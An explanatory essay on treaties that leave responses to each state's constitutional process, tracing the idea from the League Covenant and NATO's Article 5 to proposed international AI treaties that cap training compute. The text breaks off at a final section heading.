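# AI treaties that leave action to each state's constitutional process

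## What does it mean to bind a state through its own constitutional process?

Some treaties require the parties to respond if a stated event occurs, such as an armed attack on one of them. Drafters can write such a term in two main ways. An automatic trigger fixes the response in advance, and the event brings it into force with no further national decision. A constitutional-process clause obliges each party to respond through its own constitutional or legislative procedures, which may mean a cabinet order in one country and a parliamentary vote in another. The best-known clause of this sort is in the North Atlantic Treaty, the 1949 defence pact behind NATO. Drafters of AI agreements now face the same choice, because a limit on the most powerful AI systems is of little use until governments know what they must do when somebody exceeds it.

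A constitutional-process clause lets a country keep control of its army and its trade policy. In law, a promise to act if parliament agrees is generally still binding, though it can sound like no promise at all. How strongly it binds the state depends on a few words of drafting.

### Signing, ratifying and making law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out how states make, perform and leave treaties. A treaty may be called a "convention", a "protocol" or an "agreement", and according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* the same basic rules apply to each. The guide also describes those rules as customary law, meaning that they bind states through long practice and not only through consent to a text. As customary law, they would bind even the United States, which never ratified the Vienna Convention.

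Where a treaty is subject to ratification, a signature shows that a state is willing to continue the process, but, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, it does not establish consent to be bound. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

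Ratification is the act by which a state, after its domestic approval procedure, confirms to other states that a treaty binds it. The government normally does this by depositing or exchanging a formal document. A parliament's vote is a separate, domestic event, though journalists often write that the parliament "ratified" the treaty. After a favourable vote, a government can go years without depositing anything. Once a state has consented and the treaty is in force for it, the state is a "party".

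A treaty in force creates duties between states, but it does not necessarily create duties for a company in one of them, such as a chip exporter. Most governments need an implementing law, a national law that gives the treaty's obligations effect on companies, officials and courts. Some treaties are self-executing, which means that domestic courts can apply them without an implementing law. According to a report of the Australian Parliament, a treaty can qualify in some countries if it contains clear rights and obligations. In *Medellín v. Texas* (reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court held that an obligation can bind the United States internationally without binding its state courts.

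### Where national procedure comes in

National procedure can apply when a state joins a treaty, turns its obligations into national law, responds to a breach or other dangerous act by someone else, or leaves the treaty.

In the mid-nineteenth century, states began to write into their constitutions a requirement that the legislature approve treaties. *International Foreign Relations Law* describes this trend as continuing today, with a rise in supermajority requirements. Ratification exists partly so that governments can reflect on a treaty and deal with their constitutional requirements before they commit, according to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Commission gave this explanation in its commentary on the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the text from which states negotiated the Vienna Convention.

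The Commission distinguished binding a state to a treaty from making national law. Some constitutional rules limit a government's power to conclude a treaty, while others limit only its power to enforce a validly concluded treaty at home. A government constrained only in enforcement is still bound internationally. In an 1829 passage quoted in Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a treaty is usually a contract between nations, which each party carries out by its own sovereign power.

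The Vienna Convention regulates how a state withdraws from a treaty internationally, but national law determines whether its parliament must approve the exit. Under the Convention, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. It must give notice in writing, and if anyone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs the withdrawal document, the other parties may demand proof of the signer's authority. Drafters can still influence a state's decision to leave through the length of the notice period. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a treaty that caps AI training, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to complete.

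Responding to someone else's act differs from approving a treaty, implementing it or withdrawing from it. A legislature that approves a treaty or passes an implementing law has a text in front of it and can take its time, and a state that withdraws is deciding about its own future. A state responding to someone else's act can't choose the timing, and it must decide on facts nobody knew at ratification while other parties wait. Its legislature may have approved the general promise ten years earlier, but the constitutional-process clause brings the particular case back to a national body. Whatever the treaty leaves to that body, such as whether to impose sanctions or use force, is a reserved decision.

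### From automatic trigger to consultation

Response clauses differ in how much they leave to each state. The strictest use an automatic trigger, so that the consequence follows from the event and governments have nothing left to decide. Others require each party to act towards the stated goal but let it choose the means through its own institutions, so one party may ban exports while its neighbour imposes a financial penalty. The loosest require only consultation, and a party can meet that duty by attending and talking in good faith.

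The middle of that scale is broad, because a clause can leave open when a party acts, what it does, or whether it does anything. Two clauses may both contain the words "in accordance with its constitutional processes" and still be far apart on the scale.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that warns of extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty against artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties need not enforce the ban on states outside the treaty. Under Article I of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" against development in those states. Because of the "or", a party can comply by doing nothing.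 This is looser than a duty to consult, since no party has to attend a meeting, but stricter in one respect, since impeding other parties' reasonable measures is a breach.

*Article XII* of another draft treaty against ASI, from If Anyone Builds It, authorises parties to take "Protective Actions" against dangerous development. This gives a government that wants to act a legal argument for doing so, but it does not require any government to act, so it does not belong on a scale of duties.

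### Why the clause still binds

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this basic rule *pacta sunt servanda*. The duty of good faith gives a constitutional-process clause its force. Treaties often leave a choice to one party, and international courts have limited how states use such choices. The International Law Commission collected examples of these rulings. In a 1952 case about Morocco, the International Court of Justice accepted that the customs authorities had the power to value goods, but held that they must use it "reasonably and in good faith". In 1910, an arbitral tribunal ruled that Great Britain could regulate fisheries in which it had granted rights to Americans, but only through regulations that were made in good faith and did not violate the treaty.

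A reserved decision seems to come with the same limit. A government that has promised to respond through its constitutional process would have to start that process. It could not keep the question off its parliament's agenda or delay a vote until the danger had passed. This inference is open to challenge, because customs valuations and fishing rules differ greatly from a vote on sanctions or war, and a court would probably give a legislature far more discretion than it gave Moroccan customs officers. Bad faith is also hard to prove when the government has held a real debate and vote.

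Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so it cannot defend a breach by saying that its constitution prevented it from complying. This rule is compatible with a constitutional-process clause because the clause makes the national procedure part of the treaty obligation. A party that takes three weeks to hold the required vote is doing what the treaty requires, not using its own law to excuse late performance. Article 27 still applies to whatever the treaty demands beyond the procedure.

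Article 46 is the only provision of the Convention that lets a state rely on its constitution against a treaty, and it is narrow. A state may claim that its consent was invalid because it broke its own rules on who can conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. "Manifest" means objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. The Commission had in mind a head of state who signs a treaty on his own responsibility, against an unequivocal provision of the constitution. It had little sympathy for wider claims. Governments had argued before that their treaties were unconstitutional, but the Commission found no example in which the other side accepted the argument. It observed that in most of the diplomatic incidents, the government wanted to escape the treaty for other reasons.

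Article 46 concerns whether a state's consent was valid when it joined the treaty. If the state ratified properly, its parliament's refusal to act ten years later does not invalidate that consent.

### If the legislature votes no

If the event occurs and the legislature refuses the government's request for authority to respond, international law treats the refusal as the state's own act. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) count the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, "whether the organ exercises legislative, executive, judicial or any other functions". The government could hardly plead *force majeure*, the defence for events that make performance materially impossible, because that defence requires a cause beyond the state's control and the legislature is part of the state.

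That settles who has acted, but not whether the act is a breach. Under Article 12 of the same articles, a state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires. Whether there is a breach therefore depends on how the obligation is worded, and three formulas lead to different results.

If each party "shall impose sanctions in accordance with its constitutional processes", the most natural reading is that the state must impose sanctions and its process determines only how and when. If the legislature votes no, the state is in breach, even if the vote was lawful under domestic law. If each party "shall take such action as it deems necessary, in accordance with its constitutional processes", each party decides for itself what action is needed. A legislature that considers the facts honestly and decides to do nothing has met the obligation. If each party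 "shall submit a proposal for sanctions to its legislature within thirty days", the duty ends with the submission. The government breaches the treaty if it misses the deadline, but not if the legislature rejects the proposal.

Even if "shall impose" makes a legislature's refusal a breach, the reference to constitutional processes still excuses delay and lets each party use its own kind of legal instrument. This is the reply to the reasonable objection that every government follows its constitution anyway, so the reference seems to add nothing unless it protects the legislature's freedom to refuse. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter looks to the ordinary meaning of the terms, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, together with the parties' later practice. If the text remains ambiguous, Article 32 allows the interpreter to consult the negotiating record. A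 delegation that wants its parliament to be free to refuse would do better to say so in the text than to rely on winning this argument later.

If a state breaches a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, Article 60 lets the other parties agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with that state alone or among all the parties. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and that state without the others' agreement. These remedies are not available against a state that lawfully declines to act under the "deems necessary" formula.

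### One training run, three clauses

An invented case shows how much the clauses differ in practice. A treaty caps the training of AI models at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of the computation. As in Finke's scenario, the NATO states and China have joined, and a few states with smaller but real AI capacity have not. The treaty's inspectors, using satellite images and chip-sales records, report a training run at three times the limit in one of the states outside the treaty.

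A state that is not a party to the treaty has broken no promise, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The International Law Commission's members were unanimous on this, though they disagreed about much else concerning non-parties. The treaty can therefore govern only what its parties do.

- Automatic embargo: "From the day after such a report, no party shall permit exports of AI chips to the state concerned."
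- Embargo by constitutional process: "After such a report, each party shall, in accordance with its constitutional processes, prohibit exports of AI chips to the state concerned."
- Consultation: "After such a report, the parties shall consult, at the request of any of them, on measures to take."

Under the automatic embargo, shipments must stop on Tuesday. No minister or parliament has anything to decide, because each state made its decision when it ratified. Customs officers need legal authority by Tuesday morning, so every party must already have passed an implementing law or have a legal system that lets officials apply the treaty directly. A party that put off the legislation is in breach by Tuesday night, and Article 27 prevents it from using parliamentary delay as an excuse. States can then dispute only whether the inspectors are right, which gives the inspectors a great deal of power.

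When an embargo on chips is left to each party's constitutional process, a party must begin that process immediately, but exports from some countries may continue until it is complete. Where an existing law lets a minister ban exports by order, the process may take an afternoon, and a minister who waits for weeks will struggle to show good faith. Where only the legislature can impose a ban, the government must draft a bill and get it onto the agenda. Bans may therefore start at different times, and exporters in slower countries can keep selling after others have had to stop. The clause sets no deadline, so whether a party has taken too long depends on whether it acted in good faith. If a legislature finally rejects the ban, its state is in breach, on the better reading, because the clause uses the words "shall prohibit". If the clause had instead called for "such measures as it deems necessary",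 the state would have complied despite the same vote.

The consultation clause creates no obligation unless a party asks for a meeting. The other parties must then attend and discuss the matter honestly, but they may all agree to do nothing. Chip shipments can lawfully continue throughout.

Both embargo clauses could conflict with an existing trade agreement that guarantees the non-party state access to a party's exports. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty that both states have joined governs relations between them, so the AI treaty does not release the party from the trade agreement. The party could then be obliged to supply chips to the non-party state while also being obliged to its fellow parties to withhold them. Careful drafters would check for such conflicts before ratification, or look for an exception in the trade agreement.

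A party that finds the collective response too weak may consider withdrawing. Finke suggests that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", a ground for withdrawal under Article 62. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and parties who wrote a clause about training runs in non-party states plainly foresaw them. The party would therefore need a withdrawal clause in the treaty itself. With the four months' notice that Finke proposes, the training limit would still bind the party until the notice period ended, while the training run in the non-party state continued.

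## Where did the constitutional-process clause come from?

Before the constitutional-process clause, there was an automatic trigger in the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War wrote in 1919. League members promised to try arbitration or a League inquiry before fighting. Under Article 16, a member that broke this promise and went to war had automatically (*ipso facto*) committed an act of war against all the others, which undertook "immediately" to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it. This duty does not depend on a vote in the League or in a national parliament in the text reproduced, with notes, in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. The article was less strict about armies, since the League's Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, could only recommend what forces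 each member should contribute.

### How the League softened its own trigger

The Covenant did not settle who decides whether the triggering event has happened. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the mid-1920s, describes the argument that followed. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to rule on breaches and order the penalties. The Dutch delegate insisted that each state judge for itself, with support from Britain and from Lord Robert Cecil, who represented South Africa. Small countries also disliked the penalties themselves. Sweden's government feared that a great power under blockade might occupy a weaker neighbour to protect its economic interests. In Switzerland, 15% of residents were foreigners, so a ban on dealings between nationals would have meant economic war inside the country.

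On 4 October 1921 the League's Assembly, in which every member had a vote, adopted nineteen resolutions on Article 16. A newspaper article archived on Papers Past, *Economic Sanctions*, gives their text. Under the third resolution, an aggressor's act could not by itself create a state of war and only entitled the other members to declare one. Under the fourth, each member had to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council would recommend a starting date and a joint plan for sanctions, and urge governments to pass the necessary laws in advance.

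The fourth resolution also stated that members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty. So imposing the penalty remained compulsory, but only for a government that had first found a breach. A government that did not want to impose it could dispute the facts.

The Assembly intended these as interim rules until formal amendments to Article 16 came into force, but the amendments never did. In 1923 neither Britain nor France would ratify the first of them as it stood, according to a New Zealand report on that year's Assembly, now at the National Library of New Zealand. The report also covers that year's Corfu crisis, in which Italy seized a Greek island. Its author thought economic sanctions had almost no hope of success, because the United States and other non-members would not have respected a blockade.

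### Sanctions against Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later the members of the Council found that it had violated the Covenant, which led to the only large test of the interim rules of 1921. Gilbert, the US consul in Geneva, explained the procedure in a telegram to Washington (*The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*). League members believed that each state was individually responsible for deciding on sanctions and applying them. They therefore coordinated through a committee that was legally a conference of governments, not an organ of the League. According to Gilbert, one advantage of this arrangement was that Austria and Hungary could stand aside without putting their membership in question.

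The committee proposed an arms embargo, a ban on loans, a ban on imports from Italy and a ban on exporting certain materials to it, such as rubber and tin. A fifth proposal dealt with mutual support among the states applying sanctions. The League's own review of the year, at the National Library of Scotland, records how governments responded:

| Measure | Governments accepting | Governments enforcing |
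|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | 52 | 50 |
| Ban on loans and credit | 52 | 47 |
| Ban on Italian imports | 50 | 43 |
| Ban on listed exports | 51 | 51 |

The sanctions were to start on 18 November, six weeks after the finding against Italy. Several countries had constitutional difficulties, and the committee asked governments to apply at once whatever they could without new legislation. Evidently, not all of the advance laws that the Assembly had called for in 1921 were in place. Ireland's parliament passed a special act that included the text of the committee's proposals, according to the Irish Statute Book. Poland endorsed every sanction but, according to Time's *The League Sanctions*, reserved the right to take delivery of warships that Italians were building for it near Trieste. Albania, Austria and Hungary refused to take part.

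Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936. National procedure seems to explain little of this failure, since about fifty governments had acted within weeks. The main problem was that they had agreed to do too little. Article 16 required members to cut off all trade, but the committee chose a list that left out oil. A proposal of 6 November to add oil, coal and steel was put off until conditions made it effective, and it never came into operation. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* adds that Mussolini used the sanctions to rally support at home. The 1921 rules did contribute to the failure by allowing members to begin with mild measures and tighten them later, which the original article did not allow.

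### Lodge's reservation

The dispute about armies was over a different article, Article 10, in which members undertook to "respect and preserve" each other's territory and independence against external aggression. The Council was to "advise" on the means. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader of the US Senate and chair of its Foreign Relations Committee, would accept this only with a reservation, a statement by which a state limits what it agrees to. In the version in Teaching American History's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, the United States "assumes no obligation" to defend any other country, or to use its forces under any article of the treaty, "unless in any particular case the Congress" provides for it.

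President Woodrow Wilson thought Lodge's text nullified the treaty, but the two men's positions were closer than their quarrel suggests. Wilson had told senators in August 1919 that Article 10 created a moral obligation, not a legal one, and that Congress would remain free to decide on war. They disagreed about whether the country owed anything before Congress voted. Under Lodge's text it owed nothing, so a refusal by Congress could never break a promise. A constitutional-process clause does not go that far, because the obligation exists from the start.

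On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the peace treaty, which contained the Covenant. Wilson's supporters voted against the version with Lodge's reservations, which failed 39 to 55, and Lodge's supporters voted against the version without them, which failed 38 to 53. On 15 March 1920 the Senate adopted an amended reservation on Article 10 by 56 votes to 26. Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237* summarises the new text as covering the country's "resources" as well as its military and naval forces. Four days later the treaty with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed, and the United States never joined the League.

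Canada, which did join, then campaigned for something similar. After failing to have Article 10 deleted, its delegates proposed an amendment under which no member need "engage in any act of war without the consent of its Parliament". The replies from other governments, collected in the League of Nations' *Amendment to Article 10 of the Covenant Proposed by the Canadian Delegation* (1923), contain most of the arguments that people still make about such clauses. France thought the amendment unnecessary because members could obviously carry out Article 10 only under their own constitutional rules, and a parliament that approved the Covenant had not given its government a permanent mandate for war. Belgium considered the matter purely domestic and feared that the public would mistake the amendment for a weakening. Greece objected to the substance. Its government wrote that Article 10 mattered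 above all for its preventive effect, which would vanish if participation "remained an uncertain factor" every time.

Canada settled for a resolution interpreting the article. All the principal powers voted in favour and many states abstained. Only Persia voted against it, but under the League's unanimity rule that was enough to defeat it. The Greek delegate, quoted in the National Library of New Zealand's report, concluded that if the great powers read the Covenant so narrowly, small states had better know it at once.

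### From the UN Charter to the Rio Treaty

The United Nations Charter of 1945 separated economic sanctions from military force, which Article 16 of the League Covenant had combined. The Security Council can order every member to impose economic sanctions. For troops, Article 43 provides for special agreements in which each member promises particular forces. Under its third paragraph, states ratify those agreements "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". The phrase therefore became part of the UN's system for using force, but it applied to how states joined an agreement rather than how they responded to an attack.

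The US Congress built on that distinction in the United Nations Participation Act of 1945. The Act required Congress to approve any special agreement by act or joint resolution, which was Lodge's old formula. Once Congress had approved an agreement, the President could supply the promised forces, up to a fixed limit, at the Security Council's call without a second vote. This arrangement has never been tested, because no state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

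The Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact among American states, brought back the League's idea that an attack on one is an attack on all. Each party "undertakes to assist in meeting the attack". A two-thirds majority can impose measures such as breaking diplomatic relations or cutting off trade, and these bind even the states that voted against them. The one exception, in Article 20, is that "no State shall be required to use armed force without its consent." Mexico defied a binding decision in 1964, when it kept its embassy in Havana after the parties voted to cut relations with Cuba.

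### The bargain of 1949

West European governments wanted a stronger commitment from the North Atlantic Treaty, because a promise that left Congress to deliberate while Soviet troops advanced gave them little reassurance. France and Belgium had been invaded in both world wars, and the United States had entered each war more than two years after it began. Five of the governments had signed the Brussels Treaty in March 1948, promising a victim of attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power", and they hoped the United States would agree to similar wording.

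A December 1948 draft of the North Atlantic Treaty came close to what the Europeans wanted. Each party would take "such military or other action" as "may be necessary". In February 1949 the leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, objected that this looked like a commitment to go to war automatically. The final Article 5 was a compromise in which each party "will assist" the victim by taking "forthwith" such action "as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". It kept an explicit mention of force for the Europeans and answered the senators' objection with a small change that made each party the judge of what was needed.

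The constitutional-process clause is in Article 11 of the North Atlantic Treaty. NATO's official text requires the parties to ratify the treaty and carry out its provisions "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". The UN Charter had used these words about ratification. The treaty also applies them to carrying out its provisions, including when an ally is under attack.

The Senate record is fairly clear about what Americans thought the clause reserved. Secretary of State Dean Acheson explained in March 1949 that an attack on an ally would not automatically put the United States at war, because only Congress could declare war. The Foreign Relations Committee wrote in its report that the treaty neither enlarged the President's powers as commander-in-chief nor reduced Congress's power to declare war.

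That was an agreement to leave an old argument unresolved. Senator Arthur Watkins tried to resolve it with a reservation modelled closely on Lodge's, under which the United States would owe no armed assistance unless Congress so provided in the particular case. The Senate rejected the reservation by a wide margin and approved the treaty on 21 July 1949 by 82 votes to 13. The senators who accepted "constitutional processes" were evidently unwilling to say that the country owed nothing until Congress acted. Less than two years later, senators spent months debating whether President Harry Truman could send four divisions to Europe without their approval.

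### The Pacific treaties

The United States chose a looser formula for its Pacific alliances. The 1951 ANZUS treaty with Australia and New Zealand and a separate 1951 treaty with the Philippines drop the statement that an attack on one is an attack on all. Instead, each party recognises that an attack on another in the Pacific area would be "dangerous to its own peace and safety", a phrase adapted from President James Monroe's 1823 message warning European powers away from the Americas. This wording helped in the Senate, because nobody could easily call the Monroe Doctrine a surrender of sovereignty. The 1960 treaty with Japan follows the same pattern but covers only attacks in territories under Japanese administration. Defense Priorities, a US think tank, lists all three as active US defence treaties, along with the Rio and North Atlantic treaties.

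| Text | Operative words | What the state still decides |
|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, Article 16 (1919) | "undertake immediately to subject it to the severance of all trade" | Nothing, until the 1921 resolutions |
| Lodge reservation (1919) | "assumes no obligation" unless Congress provides | Whether it owes anything |
| UN Charter, Article 43(3) (1945) | "subject to ratification" | Whether to promise forces |
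| Rio Treaty, Articles 3 and 20 (1947) | "undertakes to assist"; no force "without its consent" | Whether to use force |
| Brussels Treaty, Article IV (1948) | "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power" | Very little |
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 (1949) | "such action as it deems necessary" | What kind of action, and how much |
| ANZUS and Philippines treaties, Article IV (1951) | "would act to meet the common danger" (Philippines: "dangers") | What kind of action, by its constitutional processes |
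| Japan treaty, Article V (1960) | "in accordance with its constitutional provisions and processes" | The same |

The Pacific texts omit Article 5's phrase "as it deems necessary". On a strict reading this should make them firmer than Article 5, but it makes little difference because "act" is such a broad word. A government could argue that a diplomatic protest was an act to meet the danger.

### Is the commitment a myth?

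In his chapter "The NATO Treaty: The Commitment Myth", the American legal scholar Michael Glennon (1987) argued that these treaties commit the United States to much less than politicians and allies suppose. Article 5 does not require any party to use force, since each takes only the action it deems necessary. Article 11 leaves the decision to constitutional processes, which in the United States include Congress, and Congress may refuse. The Senate consented to the treaty after receiving assurances on these points. The United States therefore has no legal duty to fight for an ally, and a President cannot cite the treaty as authority for going to war.

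*Mutual Defense Treaties and Presidential War Powers (2026)* argues that a defence treaty can itself authorise the President to use force. This is hard to reconcile with the 1949 report in which the committee denied that the treaty increased the President's powers at all.

The usual reply to Glennon's view of the duty is that good faith narrows a state's discretion. The words "will assist" create an obligation, and "deems" requires the state to judge honestly what would restore security. Acheson said in 1949 that the United States was bound to do what in its "honest judgment" was necessary, and that he did not suppose it would choose anything short of armed force if faced with an attack on the scale of the two world wars. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice applied the good-faith limit even to a treaty that let a state refuse legal assistance if it considered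 its essential interests at risk.

Glennon's reading that the text creates no duty to fight is persuasive, because the drafters considered firmer words and rejected them. But an ally still may not do as it likes. A government would be in breach if it privately concluded that only troops could stop an invasion and then sent only relief supplies, but not if it honestly misjudged the danger. Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart, and no international court has ever ruled on Article 5.

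### What the allies did after September 2001

The allies have invoked Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO's governing council agreed that the article would apply if the attacks had come from abroad. On 2 October, after a US briefing on the evidence, it confirmed that they had. The treaty does not require the allies to decide this jointly, but doing so avoided the League's problem of each member judging the facts separately.

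The United States then asked for eight things, none of which was combat troops, and on 4 October the allies agreed to all of them. They included more intelligence sharing, better protection for US facilities, overflight rights, access to ports and airfields, and replacements for forces that the US needed elsewhere. NATO was also ready to send ships to the eastern Mediterranean and radar aircraft to the United States. Seven of these aircraft patrolled American skies until May 2002, with crews from thirteen countries.

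Each ally that fought in Afghanistan decided separately to do so. British submarines fired missiles on the first night of the campaign, 7 October 2001. Canada sent warships and later ground troops. Germany's parliament authorised up to 3,900 soldiers in November, after Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the decision to a vote of confidence in his government. Other allies gave little beyond the agreed list of support measures, and nobody accused them of breaking the North Atlantic Treaty. Australia invoked the ANZUS treaty for the first time, on 14 September, and sent special forces.

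The allies responded quickly, and their contributions varied widely, as the text allows. This is only limited evidence for the clause, because the United States preferred to run the war through a coalition it chose itself and made only modest requests under Article 5. No ally had to decide whether it deemed a more demanding action necessary.

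## Which proposed AI treaties fix the response in advance, and which leave it to states?

The formula the allies settled on in 1949 has not carried over to AI. In four published treaty texts on advanced AI, no article contains the word "constitutional", the word "legislative" or the phrase "domestic law". Similar terms appear elsewhere, but they do not refer to national procedure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft of November 2025, uses the phrase "unresolved constitutionality" in a commentary on American nuclear secrecy, and the surrounding report mentions "domestic law-enforcement agencies" that would help to find AI chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses "constitution" for the rules that shape an AI model's behaviour.

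Inexperience may explain some of this. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's draft, accompanied a 2025 book on the dangers of ASI. It says, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law." MIRI also had a different model in mind. Its paper *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime coalition and contrasts it with NATO, arguing that mutual-defence pacts deter threats while coalitions defeat them.

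These drafts have no constitutional-process clause to excuse delay, so a party that owes a result must deliver it by the date in the text, however long its parliament takes. Whether a state can choose its response therefore depends on the verb in each provision. It can choose where the text says a party "may" act, but not where it says a party "prohibits" something.

### When a training run crosses the limit

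MIRI's agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold and anyone could download many of them. Parties must also report in advance each run at or above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. A run of that size takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The drafters call their numbers guesses and deliberately set the Strict Threshold low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as that threshold allows.

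The agreement sets several consequences that require no further national decision. A party that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the approval of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international secretariat. If that body concludes nobody can verify what a set of chips is doing, the chips must stay off. Article II also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at ASI, so a government cannot defend a run by claiming a harmless purpose.

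For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility, and both must approve in writing before training starts. Either inspector could therefore stop a Brazilian university from training a medium-sized model, and Brazil's own regulator could not overrule the refusal. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, by contrast, parties report such runs to an international agency, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period any number of times.

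Miotti (2023) proposed an early version of these limits in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while at the AI company Conjecture. Each state "undertakes to prohibit" AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and to regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24, for instance through security rules and outside audits. (Miotti counted 32-bit operations and MIRI counts in 16-bit terms, so their 10^24 ceilings are not quite the same.) The treaty sets the goal, but each state writes its own regulations. Each state also writes, and regularly tests, an emergency plan for stopping a run before or just after it crosses the ceiling. Article XI protects a state's right to regulate more strictly than the treaty requires. Until the parties negotiate an international agency, nobody outside a country approves or refuses its runs.

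Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a much higher limit because it wants several governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, through one jointly owned project. Members could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. A run of 10^26 FLOP would not need the project's approval, even though it would be a hundred times over MIRI's ceiling.

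These drafts all use a number as the trigger, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) uses one only to decide which developers to audit. Under its "conditional" treaty, developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if the audits found unacceptable risks.

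That makes the institutes' judgement decisive, and their tests are weak, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. Rewording a test can change the result considerably, and the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still not help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon.

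A trigger that needs this much interpretation can't be fully automatic, because somebody has to decide each time whether the event has happened. Computation is a less precise sign of danger, but inspectors can measure it. MIRI would also prefer to limit what models can do, but its proposal limits computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Under Article IX of MIRI's agreement, each party "enacts or amends legal statutes as necessary" so that it can punish forbidden research. The legislature must set penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter, but it can choose what they are. This duty to pass an implementing law gives the legislature no say in how the country responds to anyone else.

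### Who can change the rules

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the technical body's Director-General could change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research with immediate effect if waiting would pose a security risk. Suppose researchers find a way to train the same model with a third of the computation, and the Director-General responds on 1 March by cutting the training ceiling from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Every state in the agreement would have to apply the new ceiling that day. The change would lapse at the end of March unless the Executive Council had approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

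The veto leaves its holders a decision that the other parties don't have. Even in the United States, whoever instructs the delegate controls the veto, so Congress would have no vote on a lower ceiling unless American law gave it one.

Formal amendments also need only the two council members' agreement. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council "is not obligated to adopt". Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and this one does. If the French or Kenyan parliament approved the agreement, it would be approving in advance whatever new articles the United States and China later agreed on. This amendment rule, which is unrelated to emergencies, takes more away from national procedure than any other feature of the draft.

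*If Anyone Builds It* had spread this power more widely. Its Executive Council had fifteen members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected from the world's regions, and it decided nearly everything by majority. The Director-General could make the same immediate changes for 30 days. But with only the quorum of ten present, six votes would have been enough to keep a change in force, even if the United States and China both voted against it. An amendment needed every party to accept it or, if the council recommended it, no party to reject it within 90 days. The second route resembles an opt-out rule, except that one rejection would have blocked the amendment for everyone instead of exempting the party that objected. A sceptical legislature could have stopped such an amendment by getting its government to object in time.

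MIRI narrowed the council because it believes that power over the agreement should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities" and that a treaty is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to agree. In the earlier version's annotations, MIRI had already conceded that states might not want to give an international organisation so much authority. The new arrangement returns some control to the United States and China but leaves all other states with less than before.

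Miotti gave a yearly conference in Geneva the job of making changes until a future agency could take over, but set no voting rule. Under Forethought's plan, the project may change the 10^27 figure as algorithms improve.

### When another state breaks the limit

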